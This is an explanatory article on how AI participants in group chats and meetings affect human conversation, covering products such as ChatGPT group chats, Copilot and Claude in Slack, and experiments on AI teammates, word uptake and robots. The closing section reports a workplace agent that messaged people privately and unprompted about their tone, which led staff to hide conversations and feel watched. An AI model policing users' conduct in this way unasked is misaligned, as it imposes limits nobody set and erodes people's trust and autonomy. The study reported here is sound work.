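# Effects of AI participants on conversations among groups of humans

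## What does it mean for an AI to take part in a group conversation?

An AI participant is an AI system that posts messages that all members of a human group can read. The group may be talking in a family chat, a work channel, the text chat of a video meeting, or a thread on a public forum. Bots that followed fixed rules did routine tasks in such places for decades. Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also follow a discussion and add to its substance. Researchers have begun to measure the effects on how much each person talks, how people treat each other, what they end up thinking, and how well they decide.

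OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) gives the example of friends planning a weekend trip, who add ChatGPT to their chat so that it can compare destinations, build an itinerary and write a packing list while everyone follows along. If there are four friends, two might want to go to the coast, a third might find the coast too expensive but not have said so, and the fourth might be the one who usually organises these trips. In a private chat with any one of them, ChatGPT would have only that person's wishes to serve. In the group, a list of seaside hotels answers the friend who asked for it, but the third friend may take it as a sign that the decision has been made, and the fourth has lost a job she used to do for the others. A message from the AI can also change how any two of the friends get on, whereas a private chat with an AI contains no relationship between humans. For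 example, OpenAI also proposed ChatGPT as an "impartial referee" for friendly debates, and if it rules in favour of one friend over another, the two still have to travel together.

Billing in these group chats also depended on whom ChatGPT was responding to. Each reply counted against that person's usage limit, and their subscription determined which models were available for it. So the quality of an answer that all four friends read could depend on which of them had asked. In contrast, if one person under 18 used the chat, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everybody.

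### Forms of participation

An assistant on call stays silent until a member names it, and then answers where everyone can see. Windows Report's *Microsoft Teams Now Lets You Add Copilot to Group Chats* describes a typical case, in which someone in a group chat on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and meeting service, types @Copilot and asks for a summary, a draft agenda or something from a file. Microsoft also offers a "Channel Agent" that members of a Teams channel call in the same way. The humans control when the assistant speaks, but whoever calls it has more influence than the others because they also frame the question. Another problem is whose files the assistant may open. Microsoft handles this in Copilot's group chats by keeping each participant's existing permissions.

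An AI facilitator guides the discussion without arguing for an outcome. Microsoft's Facilitator agent looks for an agenda in the meeting invitation and posts it in the chat, or asks for goals if it finds none. It also runs a timer for the topics, takes notes that everyone can edit, and tags absent colleagues whose names have come up several times. It writes up the meeting's key decisions too, and a write-up can favour one side without arguing for it, so a facilitator's neutrality depends partly on how well it summarises. Participants can also tag Facilitator for help. Microsoft's *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026) describes a change planned for February 2027, after which the agent will, on its own initiative, search the web and reply to factual questions that nobody responds to. Microsoft expects this to happen less than once per meeting.

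Researchers use the term AI teammate for an AI participant that they present to the group as an equal member, with its own opinions and contributions. In an experiment, it might have a first name, a turn like everyone else's and a ranking of the options to defend. Companies use the word more loosely. Slack (2026), the workplace chat service, calls the agents on its platform (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) "integrated teammates", and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents a version of Claude that joins Slack "as a team member". Everyone in a channel deals with the same Claude, sees what it is working on and can continue where a colleague stopped. If the customer switches on an optional "ambient" behaviour, Claude also posts unasked, for instance about an unresolved thread that has gone quiet. Colleagues still assign most of its work, so by the researchers' definition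 it is closer to an assistant with initiative than to an equal member.

An AI participant is undisclosed if the other members have not been told that it is an AI. The workplace products label their agents, but on an open forum, anyone with some technical skill can connect a language model to an ordinary account, and other users can judge what it is only from its messages. Experimenters also sometimes hide the fact that a participant is an AI, to separate the effect of what it writes from the effect of the label "AI".

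Groups can also contain several agents at once. *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Slack's new coding channels opened in August 2026 with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub, Vercel and Cognition. When a member tags an agent in any conversation, the agent opens a dedicated channel where the whole team can watch the plan and the code changes. Engineers had mostly used such agents alone, where their colleagues couldn't see the work. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) described a demonstration in which Cognition's agent Devin picked up a bug report from an engineering channel and tagged the engineer responsible for that part of the code. Halfway through, a designer added a design file to the channel, and Devin incorporated it.

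An AI can affect a group without taking part in it. TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) reported a test of a private chat with Meta AI that runs alongside a conversation and uses its context. The other members see only what the user decides to post after reading the AI's replies. The same thing happens whenever people consult a chatbot and paste the result into the conversation. David Petrou, founder of the group-chat company Continua, used the phrase "dueling ChatGPT responses" for cases where friends each come back with what ChatGPT told them.

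### Where AI participants are in use

OpenAI began piloting group chats in ChatGPT on 13 November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later started extending them to all logged-in users worldwide. Members could invite up to twenty people. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to reply or stay quiet depending on the flow of the conversation, and a member could always get a reply by mentioning its name. Group chats did not use ChatGPT's personal memory, which holds what a user has told it in earlier private chats. Otherwise, ChatGPT could have revealed that information to the rest of the group.

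Demand for group chats with ChatGPT was doubtful from the start. According to Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats*, most users at the time preferred to talk to an AI one-to-one, and many found it awkward to address a bot in front of others, much like asking Siri a question in public. Axios also mentioned bots that interrupt or help too eagerly, as the paperclip Clippy did in Microsoft Office. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI stopped letting people create or join group chats, and it planned to make existing ones read-only. The company explained in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it wanted to simplify the product. The notice included no usage figures, so the retirement is only weak evidence about whether groups liked having ChatGPT in their chats.

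Within three months, OpenAI returned to the idea in a different form. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026), from the developer conference on 29 September, presents ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate" and gives its audience as 1.2 billion people a week. The phrase refers to ChatGPT Space, which *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes as a workspace where people and AI edit the same documents, with comments alongside. The participants now share a document, and their conversation happens around it. By 20 November, OpenAI was opening Space to Plus subscribers as well, according to *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users* (Bonifacic, 2026). *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was also coming to Slack and Teams, where work teams already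 talk.

Members of a WhatsApp group can tag @Meta AI, or could until recently. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) collected complaints from September 2026 that the tag had stopped working. Meta had not confirmed any change, and WhatsApp's help pages still listed the feature. One possible explanation is a privacy setting that blocks the AI in a given chat. Three months earlier, a chain message about that setting had circulated in the Netherlands, warning that Meta AI was reading along in groups. Hart van Nederland's *Kettingbericht gaat rond op WhatsApp* (2026) reported that the warning was false because Meta AI receives messages only when a member calls it, although it is not entirely clear which messages it then receives. People who believe that a company's AI is listening may write differently even if it is not.

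Users can add Continua's bot to a text-message group by its phone number, and on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers and hobby communities, by its user name. Discord withdrew its own chatbot, Clyde, at the end of 2023. Since March 2025, users of the social network X have been able to tag the chatbot Grok in a reply and get its answer in the public thread, which may have thousands of readers, most of whom do not know each other.

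Judging by these announcements, most of the growth in 2026 was in workplaces, where an administrator decides which agents join and members cannot easily leave the channel. In groups of friends, the AI usually responds only when someone calls on it.

### Influence, cohesion and psychological safety

Social psychologists studied how groups influence their members long before AI systems joined group conversations. In experiments published between 1951 and 1956, Solomon Asch put one real participant in a room with six to eight others who were secretly working for him. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. People who did this alone were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. On 12 of the 18 rounds, Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 participants went along with the majority in about 37 per cent of their answers on those rounds,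 though roughly a quarter of them never did.

The experiment's variations are as relevant to AI participants as its main result. A single opponent had almost no effect, while three had about as much as a larger majority. When one other person gave the correct answer, participants yielded to the majority only about a quarter as often. An AI could therefore, in principle, have little effect as someone's only opponent but a large effect as their ally.

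Asch's participants later gave different reasons for conforming. Some had come to believe that the majority was right, while others knew it was wrong but did not want to stand out. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named these two processes informational and normative influence. Informational influence is changing one's view because others seem to know something. Normative influence is going along with others to be accepted or to avoid standing out. Deutsch and Gerard repeated the line task with participants seated behind partitions, who answered anonymously by pressing a button. Conformity fell but did not disappear, as one would expect if both processes were at work. When they promised a prize to the groups with the fewest errors, participants conformed more, even though the majority was wrong and conforming worsened their group's score.

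An AI participant could exert informational influence because many people treat it as well informed. Normative influence is harder to picture, since it requires members to care what the AI thinks of them or how they look to the other humans when they contradict it. Several agents that agree with each other could exert either kind of influence, but three answers from the same underlying model are much weaker evidence than three independent judgments.

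Cohesion is the members' sense of belonging together and their wish to stay in the group. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Psychological safety is the members' belief that they can speak up without punishment or humiliation. Amy Edmondson established a measure of it in 1999 in a study of 51 work teams at a manufacturing company, with items such as whether the team holds mistakes against people. Teams that scored higher also did more of what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help and discussing errors. A cohesive group can have little psychological safety. The friend who keeps quiet about the price of the coast may do so because she likes the others and does not want to spoil the plan.

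### How the experiments work

In a simple experiment, a researcher sorts 300 people into 100 triads (groups of three, the usual size in this field) and randomly assigns an AI participant to 50 of them. The other 50 triads form the all-human control group. Random assignment makes the two sets alike on average in talkativeness, mood and everything else, so a difference at the end, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the AI. In a field study of teams that chose to add an AI, a difference could have another cause, because those teams may have differed from the others from the start.

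The sample in this experiment looks like 300 people, but chance assigned 100 groups. Members of a triad read the same messages and react to each other, and one funny member can raise the ratings of all three. For an outcome that belongs to the whole group, such as its decision or its participation inequality (how unevenly turns or words are spread over the members), there is only one value per triad anyway. For individual outcomes, the usual correction multiplies the variance of the average by

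1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of the group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between groups. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.3 the factor is 1.6, and the 300 people carry about as much information as 188 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this reports too much certainty. Nor does adding groups widen the sample of AIs: if all 50 triads meet the same model with the same instructions, the result holds for that model and those instructions.

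An AI's effect is harder to isolate when it replaces a human member, and every available comparison has a drawback. Compared with a group of three people, a group of two people and an AI has both gained an AI and lost a person. If the two people report less warmth, the AI may have made the conversation less friendly, or they may miss having a third person to like. Some measures also depend on the number of speakers. The Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality, reaches at most 0.67 among three speakers and 0.5 among two, so a researcher who counts only the humans' words could find more equal participation in the AI groups even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

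| Comparison | What else changes | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three people against two people and an AI | One human fewer | What happens when an AI takes a person's seat |
| The same number of people with and without an AI | One more speaker and more text to read | What happens when an AI joins an existing group |
| Two people and an AI against two people and an AI with other instructions | Nothing but the AI's conduct | Which conduct is better, but not whether to have an AI at all |

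It has become harder to keep AI out of control groups. Participants who take part online from home can open a chatbot in another window and paste its suggestions into the discussion. A group of three humans then has a hidden AI adviser, which makes the effect of the visible AI look smaller or larger than it is. Researchers can ask participants about this afterwards or record when someone leaves the browser tab, but neither check catches someone using a chatbot on their phone.

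## Does the AI do most of the talking?

In the experiments that counted messages, an AI teammate usually posted more than any human in its group. Whether it dominated the conversation depends on the measure, because an AI can rank first on one measure and last on another.

### Measures of dominance

The simplest measure of how much each member talks is their share of the turns, which in a text chat are messages. Their share of the words also accounts for the length of those turns. The variance of turns measures how unevenly turns are spread across the whole group. It is the average squared difference between each member's number of turns and the group's mean, so it is zero if everyone posts equally often. Uptake is how much the other members later use what someone has said.

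Suppose that Ana, Ben and an AI discuss where to hold a conference and post 30 messages between them:

| | Messages | Share of messages | Words | Share of words | Messages someone else took up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 40% | 120 | 20% | 6 |
| Ben | 10 | 33% | 120 | 20% | 5 |
| AI | 8 | 27% | 360 | 60% | 2 |

The AI writes most of the words, but it posts least often, and Ana and Ben make little use of what it writes. The variance of turns is only 2.7, so the conversation is balanced by that measure. If the AI had posted 20 messages and Ana and Ben five each, the variance would be 50, even though the two humans would have posted equally often.

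"Balanced participation" can mean that the AI leaves room for the humans, or that no human talks over another. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment that found balance in the second sense. Small groups of sports fans predicted the results of baseball games together, with AI agents that responded to the discussion but did not start topics of their own. With the agents present, it was less likely that a few participants would dominate. This could be true even if the agents wrote a lot.

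### How Group Communication Analysis works

Much of the evidence on AI teammates comes from one laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. The laboratory measures uptake with Group Communication Analysis (GCA). Nia Nixon (formerly publishing as Nia Dowell), who leads this research, developed the method with Tristan Nixon and Arthur Graesser. Their paper, *Group Communication Analysis* (2018), applies it to the chats of 840 psychology students, among other data.

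GCA starts with participation. It takes a member's share of the messages and subtracts the share that each member would have if all posted equally often:

participation = (own messages ÷ all messages) − 1/k,

where k is the number of members. Ana scores 0.40 − 0.33 = 0.07, Ben scores 0 and the AI scores −0.07. The scores within a group always add up to zero. Length makes no difference, so the AI's 360 words do not count here.

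The other measures depend on what the messages are about. A technique called latent semantic analysis gives each word a vector with a few hundred dimensions, based on which words occur in the same documents in a large collection of texts. The vectors for "storm" and "blizzard" point in similar directions. A message's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the messages have nothing in common.

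To see how far Ben takes up what Ana says, GCA finds every message of Ben's that comes directly after one of Ana's and averages the similarities of these pairs. It does the same for messages two places apart, three places apart and so on, up to a limit w that the researcher chooses:

responsivity of Ben to Ana = (1/w) × [s(1) + s(2) + … + s(w)],

where s(1) is the average for neighbouring messages, s(2) the average for messages two places apart, and so on. Ben's overall responsivity is the mean of his responsivity to Ana and to the AI. His social impact is the mean of their responsivity to him. His internal cohesion is his responsivity to himself, which is high if he keeps returning to the same content.

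For newness, GCA splits each message's vector into a part that earlier messages already covered ("given") and a part that they did not ("new"):

newness = |new| ÷ (|new| + |given|).

Communication density is the length of the message's vector divided by the number of words.

These scores measure whether people write about similar things, which is not quite the same as listening. "Good idea, let's do that" acknowledges a proposal but scores low because it shares almost no content with it. Two people who each keep repeating their own opinion of the same hotel get scores that make them look responsive. Density also tends to fall as messages get longer, because words that point in different directions add less and less to the vector's length.

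### The mountain-rescue experiment

In autumn 2025, undergraduates at Irvine had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send a rescue team after a climber stranded near a summit as a storm approached. Partway through, the experimenters revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route. Nixon and six colleagues published the results in July 2026 as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes them in detail.

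Seventeen teams consisted of three students. The other 16 consisted of two students and an AI nicknamed "Clever Lamarr". The AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with instructions to behave like a peer and avoid a chatbot's service language. These teams had places for 83 students, but the reported number is 80. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory has a similar gap, with 179 students for 185 places, so probably a few teams were a member short or a few students' data are missing.

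The AI had the highest participation score in all 16 of its teams. If each of the three members had been equally likely to come first, the odds of this would be about one in 43 million, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the ranking doesn't measure the size of the lead, since an AI could come first with 36 per cent of the messages or with 60. The AI also came first or joint first for internal cohesion in 14 teams, and it scored significantly lower than the students on newness and density.

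Here, "the least new information" means the least per message, so an AI that posts often could still add more new material to a conversation than anyone else. Summaries count as old material even if the group needs them.

More surprisingly, the students' average responsivity and social impact were both about a third lower in teams with an AI than in all-human teams (0.065 against 0.098 for responsivity, and 0.068 against 0.099 for social impact). The newness and density of what they wrote did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. According to SmarterArticles, Nixon's team concluded that there was "a social cost that is not reducible to lower human contribution". In other words, the students still contributed ideas, but these connected less with what others wrote.

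Students with an AI teammate also reported less belonging, a composite of feeling valued, accepted and connected (4.58 against 5.27), though this difference was right at the threshold of significance after correction for multiple tests. They also gave lower ratings for status, meaning how equally the team shared voice and influence, and that difference was significant after correction. The lower status ratings may be more an accurate description of the team than an emotional effect, since one member did post the most. *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates presented in April 2026, also found that human-only teams reported more mutual learning and felt that the group considered ideas more inclusively.

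Across the 16 AI teams, students tended to feel less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). With so few teams, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to −0.81, so the true relationship could be anywhere from negligible to very strong. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that nobody manipulated how much the AI talked. Students who already felt out of place may have written little, which would have raised the AI's share.

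### Two humans against three

Some of these differences could arise because the AI teams had two students instead of three. SmarterArticles argues against this explanation because, with fewer students in the chat, each should have had more to say, yet participation per student was lower.

If "participation" means the GCA score, this argument doesn't work. Scores in a team add up to zero, so students in all-human teams average zero, and students in a team where the AI scores above zero must average below zero. The AI had the highest score in every team, so the students' lower participation follows from how the score is calculated and is not a second finding. Each student may have typed just as much as they would have without the AI.

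The fall in responsivity is harder to dismiss, but it has a similar problem. In an AI team, the standard formula averages a student's responsivity to the other student and to the AI, so a low score could come from students who listened to each other and ignored the AI. However, the AI's own responsivity and social impact did not differ significantly from the students'. If both measures were equal for the AI and the students, then students took up each other's messages about as little as the AI's, and well below the all-human level. But with only 16 teams, a sizeable difference can easily fail to reach significance.

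The way GCA handles gaps could also exaggerate the fall. If no message of Ben's comes exactly three places after one of Ana's, s(3) counts as zero, as if Ben had ignored her. In a chat of 30 messages in random order, where the AI writes 18 and the two students write six each, the students' scores would get these zeros at roughly one distance in five. If all three wrote ten messages each, this would almost never happen. The problem also mostly disappears in longer chats. How much it matters therefore depends on how many messages the teams exchanged and how many more the AI wrote than the students.

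An earlier experiment from the same laboratory provides the best evidence that having one fewer human does not automatically lower responsivity. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) also compared three students with two students and an AI, using the same method. The students' responsivity was 0.092 with the AI and 0.080 without, which is not a significant difference. If going from three humans to two were enough to lower responsivity, it should have fallen there too. The result also counts against a general claim that AI teammates make people less responsive to each other.

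Nixon and colleagues also ran four tests of whether the gap between the two kinds of team changed around the moment when the students learned of the climber's recklessness, and found no difference in how the teams changed. They interpreted this to mean that the AI's negative effect "appears immediate rather than emergent". That is plausible, but an effect of team size or an artefact of the scoring would also be present from the first message. A gradual change would also be hard to detect, because comparing parts of an 18-minute chat leaves few messages in each part. Graffius suggests another possibility, that students recognised the AI's wordy style within minutes and adjusted to it.

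Graffius adds that only three men took part in the AI condition, and concludes that the results apply to one talkative AI in newly formed student teams. He thinks a differently configured AI would plausibly avoid the downside, but acknowledges that this is untested.

### A GPT-4 teammate on the moon

The earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues was larger, with 37 teams of each kind. Teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items, such as matches and a compass, by importance for survival after a crash landing on the moon or in a cold wilderness. The AI teammate ran on GPT-4 and had instructions to build on others' ideas, be friendly and adapt to their tone.

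The AI posted 23 messages on average and each student in its teams posted 17, a difference that fell just short of significance. But the AI's messages averaged about 31 words, compared with about eight for the students'. The paper's table swaps these two figures, but the text and the significance tests make clear which is which. These averages imply that the AI wrote about 40 per cent of the messages and 72 per cent of the words. GCA's participation score counts only messages, so here it greatly understates how much of the text came from the AI.

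As in the rescue experiment, the AI repeated itself more than its human teammates did. Its internal cohesion was 0.24 against their 0.08, and its newness was 0.45 against their 0.58. It set priorities, proposed ways to sort the items and kept asking for agreement, and in many teams the students mostly answered with short confirmations. It was worse at noticing tone. When one student celebrated the finished list with the slang word "fire", the AI took the word literally and explained that fire cannot burn on the moon.

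The students asked for some of the repetition. Choi and colleagues observed that once the students recognised the AI, they began to treat it as a "secretary" and asked it to go over the list again or say which items were left. They also asked it to confirm their judgments. The students' language became more social than in the all-human teams. The AI seems to have taken over the organising and some of the thinking.

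The significance tests in this experiment treat the 216 speakers as independent, so small differences are less certain than they look. This matters little for the findings that the AI wrote much longer messages and repeated itself more, because those differences are large.

### A spoken task with a human behind the AI

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) studied speech instead of text. Teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings. One member controlled left and right, one up and down, and one the speed, and each saw only part of the surroundings. In 12 teams, the speed controller was "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. Ten other teams consisted of three participants.

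Alice spoke more often and for longer than either of the two participants on its team. But teams with Alice spoke less overall than all-human teams, and Alice spoke less often than the human speed controllers in those teams. The speed controller's job may itself call for more talking, because human speed controllers gave short commands more often than their teammates did.

The teams with Alice also steered through fewer rings. The gap was clear for the smaller rings but not significant for the largest ones. Participants came to trust Alice more over three sessions, but their teams did not catch up.

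No language model took part, so a model's wordiness cannot explain these results. The participants may have talked less because they believed that Alice was an AI. Other possible explanations are the artificial voice, the habits of an expert who needed less discussion, or the missing third participant. The researchers also ran the all-human teams first and recruited new people for the phase with Alice, so they did not randomly assign people to work with the supposed AI. The experiment is useful mainly as a warning that someone's share of the talk can be high because the others have gone quiet.

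### Why some AI participants dominate and others do not

No experiment so far has varied only how much an AI talks, but existing comparisons make some explanations more likely than others.

The choice of model is probably not the main reason the AI dominates, since this happened with both GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which come from different companies. Instructions about length are also unreliable. Choi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for short, natural replies and often got long ones. In the rescue experiment, according to Graffius, the researchers capped each AI message at 50 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 35 to 40 words. The cap didn't limit the number of messages, and the AI still posted more than anyone else.

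A limit on turns works more directly. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams over five weekly sessions. Software controlled when the AI posted, for example when the group agreed very quickly or a member fell silent, and held it to roughly 30 per cent of the turns. Most teams had three students plus the AI, so an equal share would have been 25 per cent. The AI could therefore still be the most frequent poster, although it could not take over the chat.

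The AI's role matters too. In nine of these teams, it questioned quick agreement and raised new perspectives. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out overlooked ideas, but could not propose solutions. Students rated this second, supportive AI as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet these students' ratings of their teamwork started lower than the other teams' and ended higher. It is not clear that the AI's support caused this improvement, since the teams that found it least helpful improved the most, and Nixon and colleagues suggest that coping with an unhelpful teammate may have brought the students closer. The experiment had no all-human teams, so it can't show whether either AI was better than none.

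The AI's role can also change what a group says about a moral dilemma. Yan (2025) had 217 university students discuss a dilemma about self-driving cars in groups of three, some with a supportive AI teammate, some with a contrarian one and some without AI. Discussions with the supportive AI contained more claims with reasons or qualifications than discussions without AI.

The different tasks may explain why students' responsivity fell in the rescue experiment but not in the survival one. In a ranking task, everyone has to talk about the same 15 items, so even people who hardly listen to each other produce similar messages. In an argument about what a reckless climber deserves, one student can write about blame and another about the weather. A summary of the list also helps a team that has to submit a ranking, whereas a moral discussion depends more on students answering each other's reasons.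 But the two experiments also used different models and instructions, so the task is only one possible explanation.

Helpfulness ratings alone are a poor guide to how much an AI should talk, because an AI adjusted to raise them could end up talking more and leaving people feeling less valued by their group. In the five-week study, students found the AI more helpful in the sessions in which it wrote more. In the rescue experiment, however, students felt less valued in the teams where the AI took up more of the conversation.

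## Do people relate to each other differently when an AI is present?

An AI participant can affect how people talk to each other even when it says very little, because people pick up its words and topics. In a puzzle experiment, a team of three spent the first 15 minutes calling some jewels "diamonds". Then a voice that the researchers had introduced as an AI gave a hint that mentioned "gems". The hint was useless, but the team said "gems" all eight times they referred to the jewels in the next five minutes. They also began to discuss the part of the puzzle that the hint was about, which they had ignored until then.

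### From the AI's words to the group's

People who talk together tend to settle on the same words for things. In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called these unspoken agreements "conceptual pacts". A pact saves effort, but the agreed words can influence what people talk about. Suppose ChatGPT sorts the four friends' holiday options into "budget" and "premium". If the friends adopt those words, they may talk more about money than about what they want to do on holiday. The friend who thought the coast was too expensive may then find it easier to say so, and the two who wanted to go there may start to look extravagant.

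Influence could therefore pass from words to attention, and from attention to how members see the task and each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024, revised March 2026) reports two randomised experiments that looked for such effects. It describes language, attention, shared understanding and cohesion as parallel channels that can affect each other, but the experiments did not test whether a change in one causes a change in another.

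In the first experiment, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. ChatGPT had hidden instructions to be either warm and empathetic or formal. The empathetic version often wrote "sorry" and "frustrating", and the formal one "regarding" and "investigation". Each participant then spent about five minutes face to face with an experimenter, explaining how a customer service team should handle complaints. The experimenter did not know which version the participant had used.

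People who have just answered complaints will say words like "issue" and "response" whichever version of ChatGPT they used. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues counted how many words in each utterance had also appeared in the speaker's own chat with ChatGPT, and how many had appeared in the chat of a random participant who had used the other version. The average overlap was 3.00 words with the speaker's own chat and 2.79 with the other participant's (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The difference remained when they left out utterances that mentioned the AI.

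This is good evidence that an AI's style can slightly change how people later speak to another human. The evidence that it changed what they thought is weaker. Before and after using ChatGPT, participants wrote down which strategies a team should adopt. Their later answers did not differ detectably between the two versions (p = 0.442), but the answers were short and the test could easily have missed an effect. Participants were also not in groups, and the experiment did not measure whether their conversations with the experimenter were warmer or colder.

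### The Puzzle Master

In the second experiment, Riedl and colleagues had 69 people in 20 teams of three or four work on a puzzle for 40 minutes over a video call. Each team looked at pictures of treasure chests and had to work out the rules that made some of them cursed. For example, a chest has the "octopus curse" if its gems do not touch. Every five to seven minutes, an "AI Puzzle Master" gave a hint. The hints were recordings that could not respond to anyone, so no working AI took part.

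Each of the four versions had five teams. The hints were either helpful or unhelpful, and the voice was either an actress's or a computer's, which sounded robotic. Some unhelpful hints repeated the obvious, and others were false, such as the claim that the octopus curse depended on the size of the gems.

To isolate the effect of a hint, the researchers compared two changes within the same team:

effect = (change in use of the AI's word for what it just mentioned) − (change in use of its words for things it did not mention).

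If a team was simply becoming more consistent in its vocabulary, both changes would be similar and the effect would be about zero. For the puzzle's main elements, a hint raised the use of the AI's word by an average of 6 percentage points. Sounding human mattered at least as much as being helpful. The estimates imply a rise of about 15 points for the helpful human voice, 11 for the unhelpful human voice, 6 for the helpful robotic voice and none for the unhelpful robotic voice.

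Teams also talked more about whatever the hint had just mentioned (p < 0.001), even when the hints were bad and the teams did not trust the AI. Each hint introduced a topic and a word for it at the same time, so this result doesn't show that the AI's choice of words directed their attention. A team can also take up the topic without adopting the word. After a hint about the "quadruple bypass" curse, one team worked out that this was what they had been calling "heartbreak" and kept their own word.

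The effect on members' shared view of the task is less clear. After the puzzle, they rated statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks", and the researchers measured how closely answers within a team agreed. Agreement was weakest with the unhelpful human voice and strongest with the unhelpful robotic one. Riedl and colleagues report that the four versions differed significantly, with F(3,65) = 5.5 and p = 0.041, but these figures are inconsistent. An F value that large would give a p-value of about 0.002. The 65 also implies 69 separate observations, but there were only 20 teams to compare.

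The researchers measured cohesion by counting pronouns, because people in close groups tend to say "we" more often. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams with the helpful human voice and rare in teams with the unhelpful human voice. Riedl and colleagues concluded from the pronouns that teams with the unhelpful robotic voice were the most cohesive. They suggest that members of these teams bonded against an obvious outsider, which was harder when the outsider sounded human. However, they report no significance test for the pronouns, and with five teams per version, one talkative team could produce much of the pattern.

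The experiments show only that an AI's messages can change which words people use with each other and what they talk about. Any effect on how members feel about each other is inferred. Every team worked with the Puzzle Master, so that experiment also can't show whether any version of it made a team closer or more distant than it would have been without it.

Riedl and colleagues expect that a printed instruction sheet would have similar effects. But someone can check an instruction sheet before the group reads it, while an AI writes new text for each conversation.

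### Robots that apologised and encouraged

Years before language models joined group chats, researchers had shown that how a machine behaved could make people talk to each other more. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) studied 153 people in 51 groups of three. Each group played 30 rounds of a tablet game with a small humanoid robot. Each of the four players had to lay a stretch of railway track, and if one failed, the whole group failed. The researchers rigged the game so that every player, including the robot, failed twice.

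In the "vulnerable" version, the robot made a personal remark after each round. If it had failed, it might apologise and add that "robots make mistakes too". It also told jokes and stories about its soccer team. In the neutral version, it stated facts, such as how many rounds the group had completed. In the third version, it stayed silent after each round.

| | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot | Silent robot |
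|---|---|---|---|
| Average talking time per person | 254 s | 124 s | 120 s |
| Talk to human teammates, all groups together | 178 min | 83 min | 83 min |
| Talk to the robot, all groups together | 24 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Inequality of talking time (0 = equal, 1 = one person does all the talking) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

People with the vulnerable robot talked roughly twice as much, and most of the extra talk was with each other. Compared with the neutral groups, they also spent increasing amounts of time replying to their teammates as the game went on. Afterwards they described their groups as more positive and fun, but not more supportive.

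The neutral robot made about as many remarks as the vulnerable one, yet people talked no more with it than with the silent robot, so the content of the remarks must have mattered. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the vulnerable robot's admissions of error from that of its jokes and stories, which may have given people more to react to. The robot was also limited to one scripted remark per round, far less than a typical AI teammate writes.

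Sarah Sebo, who had worked on that experiment, later found that a robot's encouragement can have a drawback. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (Sebo, Dong and colleagues, 2020) studied 39 groups of high-school students. In each group, two members worked together for 15 minutes before a third, the outsider, joined them to choose equipment for a survival scenario. In 29 groups, a tabletop robot encouraged everyone equally with remarks such as "good idea" and "mm hmm". In the other ten, it only answered questions.

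Outsiders talked slightly more after the robot encouraged them by name, about one second more in the following minute than after its other remarks. However, the robot's support seems to have replaced some of the humans' own. Teammates gave outsiders 28 seconds of small spoken acknowledgements, such as "okay" and "yeah", without the robot's support, and about 20 seconds (inferred from the averages) with it. Insiders received about 15 seconds either way. The evidence for this pattern is borderline (p = 0.045), and the direct comparison between the two sets of outsiders was not significant. The robot's support also didn't change how included the students felt. But acknowledgements from humans may be worth keeping, because students who received more of them also reported more psychological safety.

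### Five months with an agent in the team chat

Laboratory groups usually break up within an hour or two, before anyone has to live with the consequences. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied existing teams at a large technology company. Over five months, more than 20 teams had added an agent to their chats and documents. "Team Agent" answered questions, filed bug reports and proposed meetings, often unprompted. It also had a coaching function and sometimes messaged people privately about their tone. In June and July 2026, the researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

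Some participants had begun to avoid the agent. One said they had moved sensitive talk about hiring to a chat the agent could not see, and another had switched to a private chat to keep a sense of autonomy. A third felt the "need to be super positive all the time" so that the agent would not complain. Someone else compared it to "big brother" and suspected that their team now used the team chat less.

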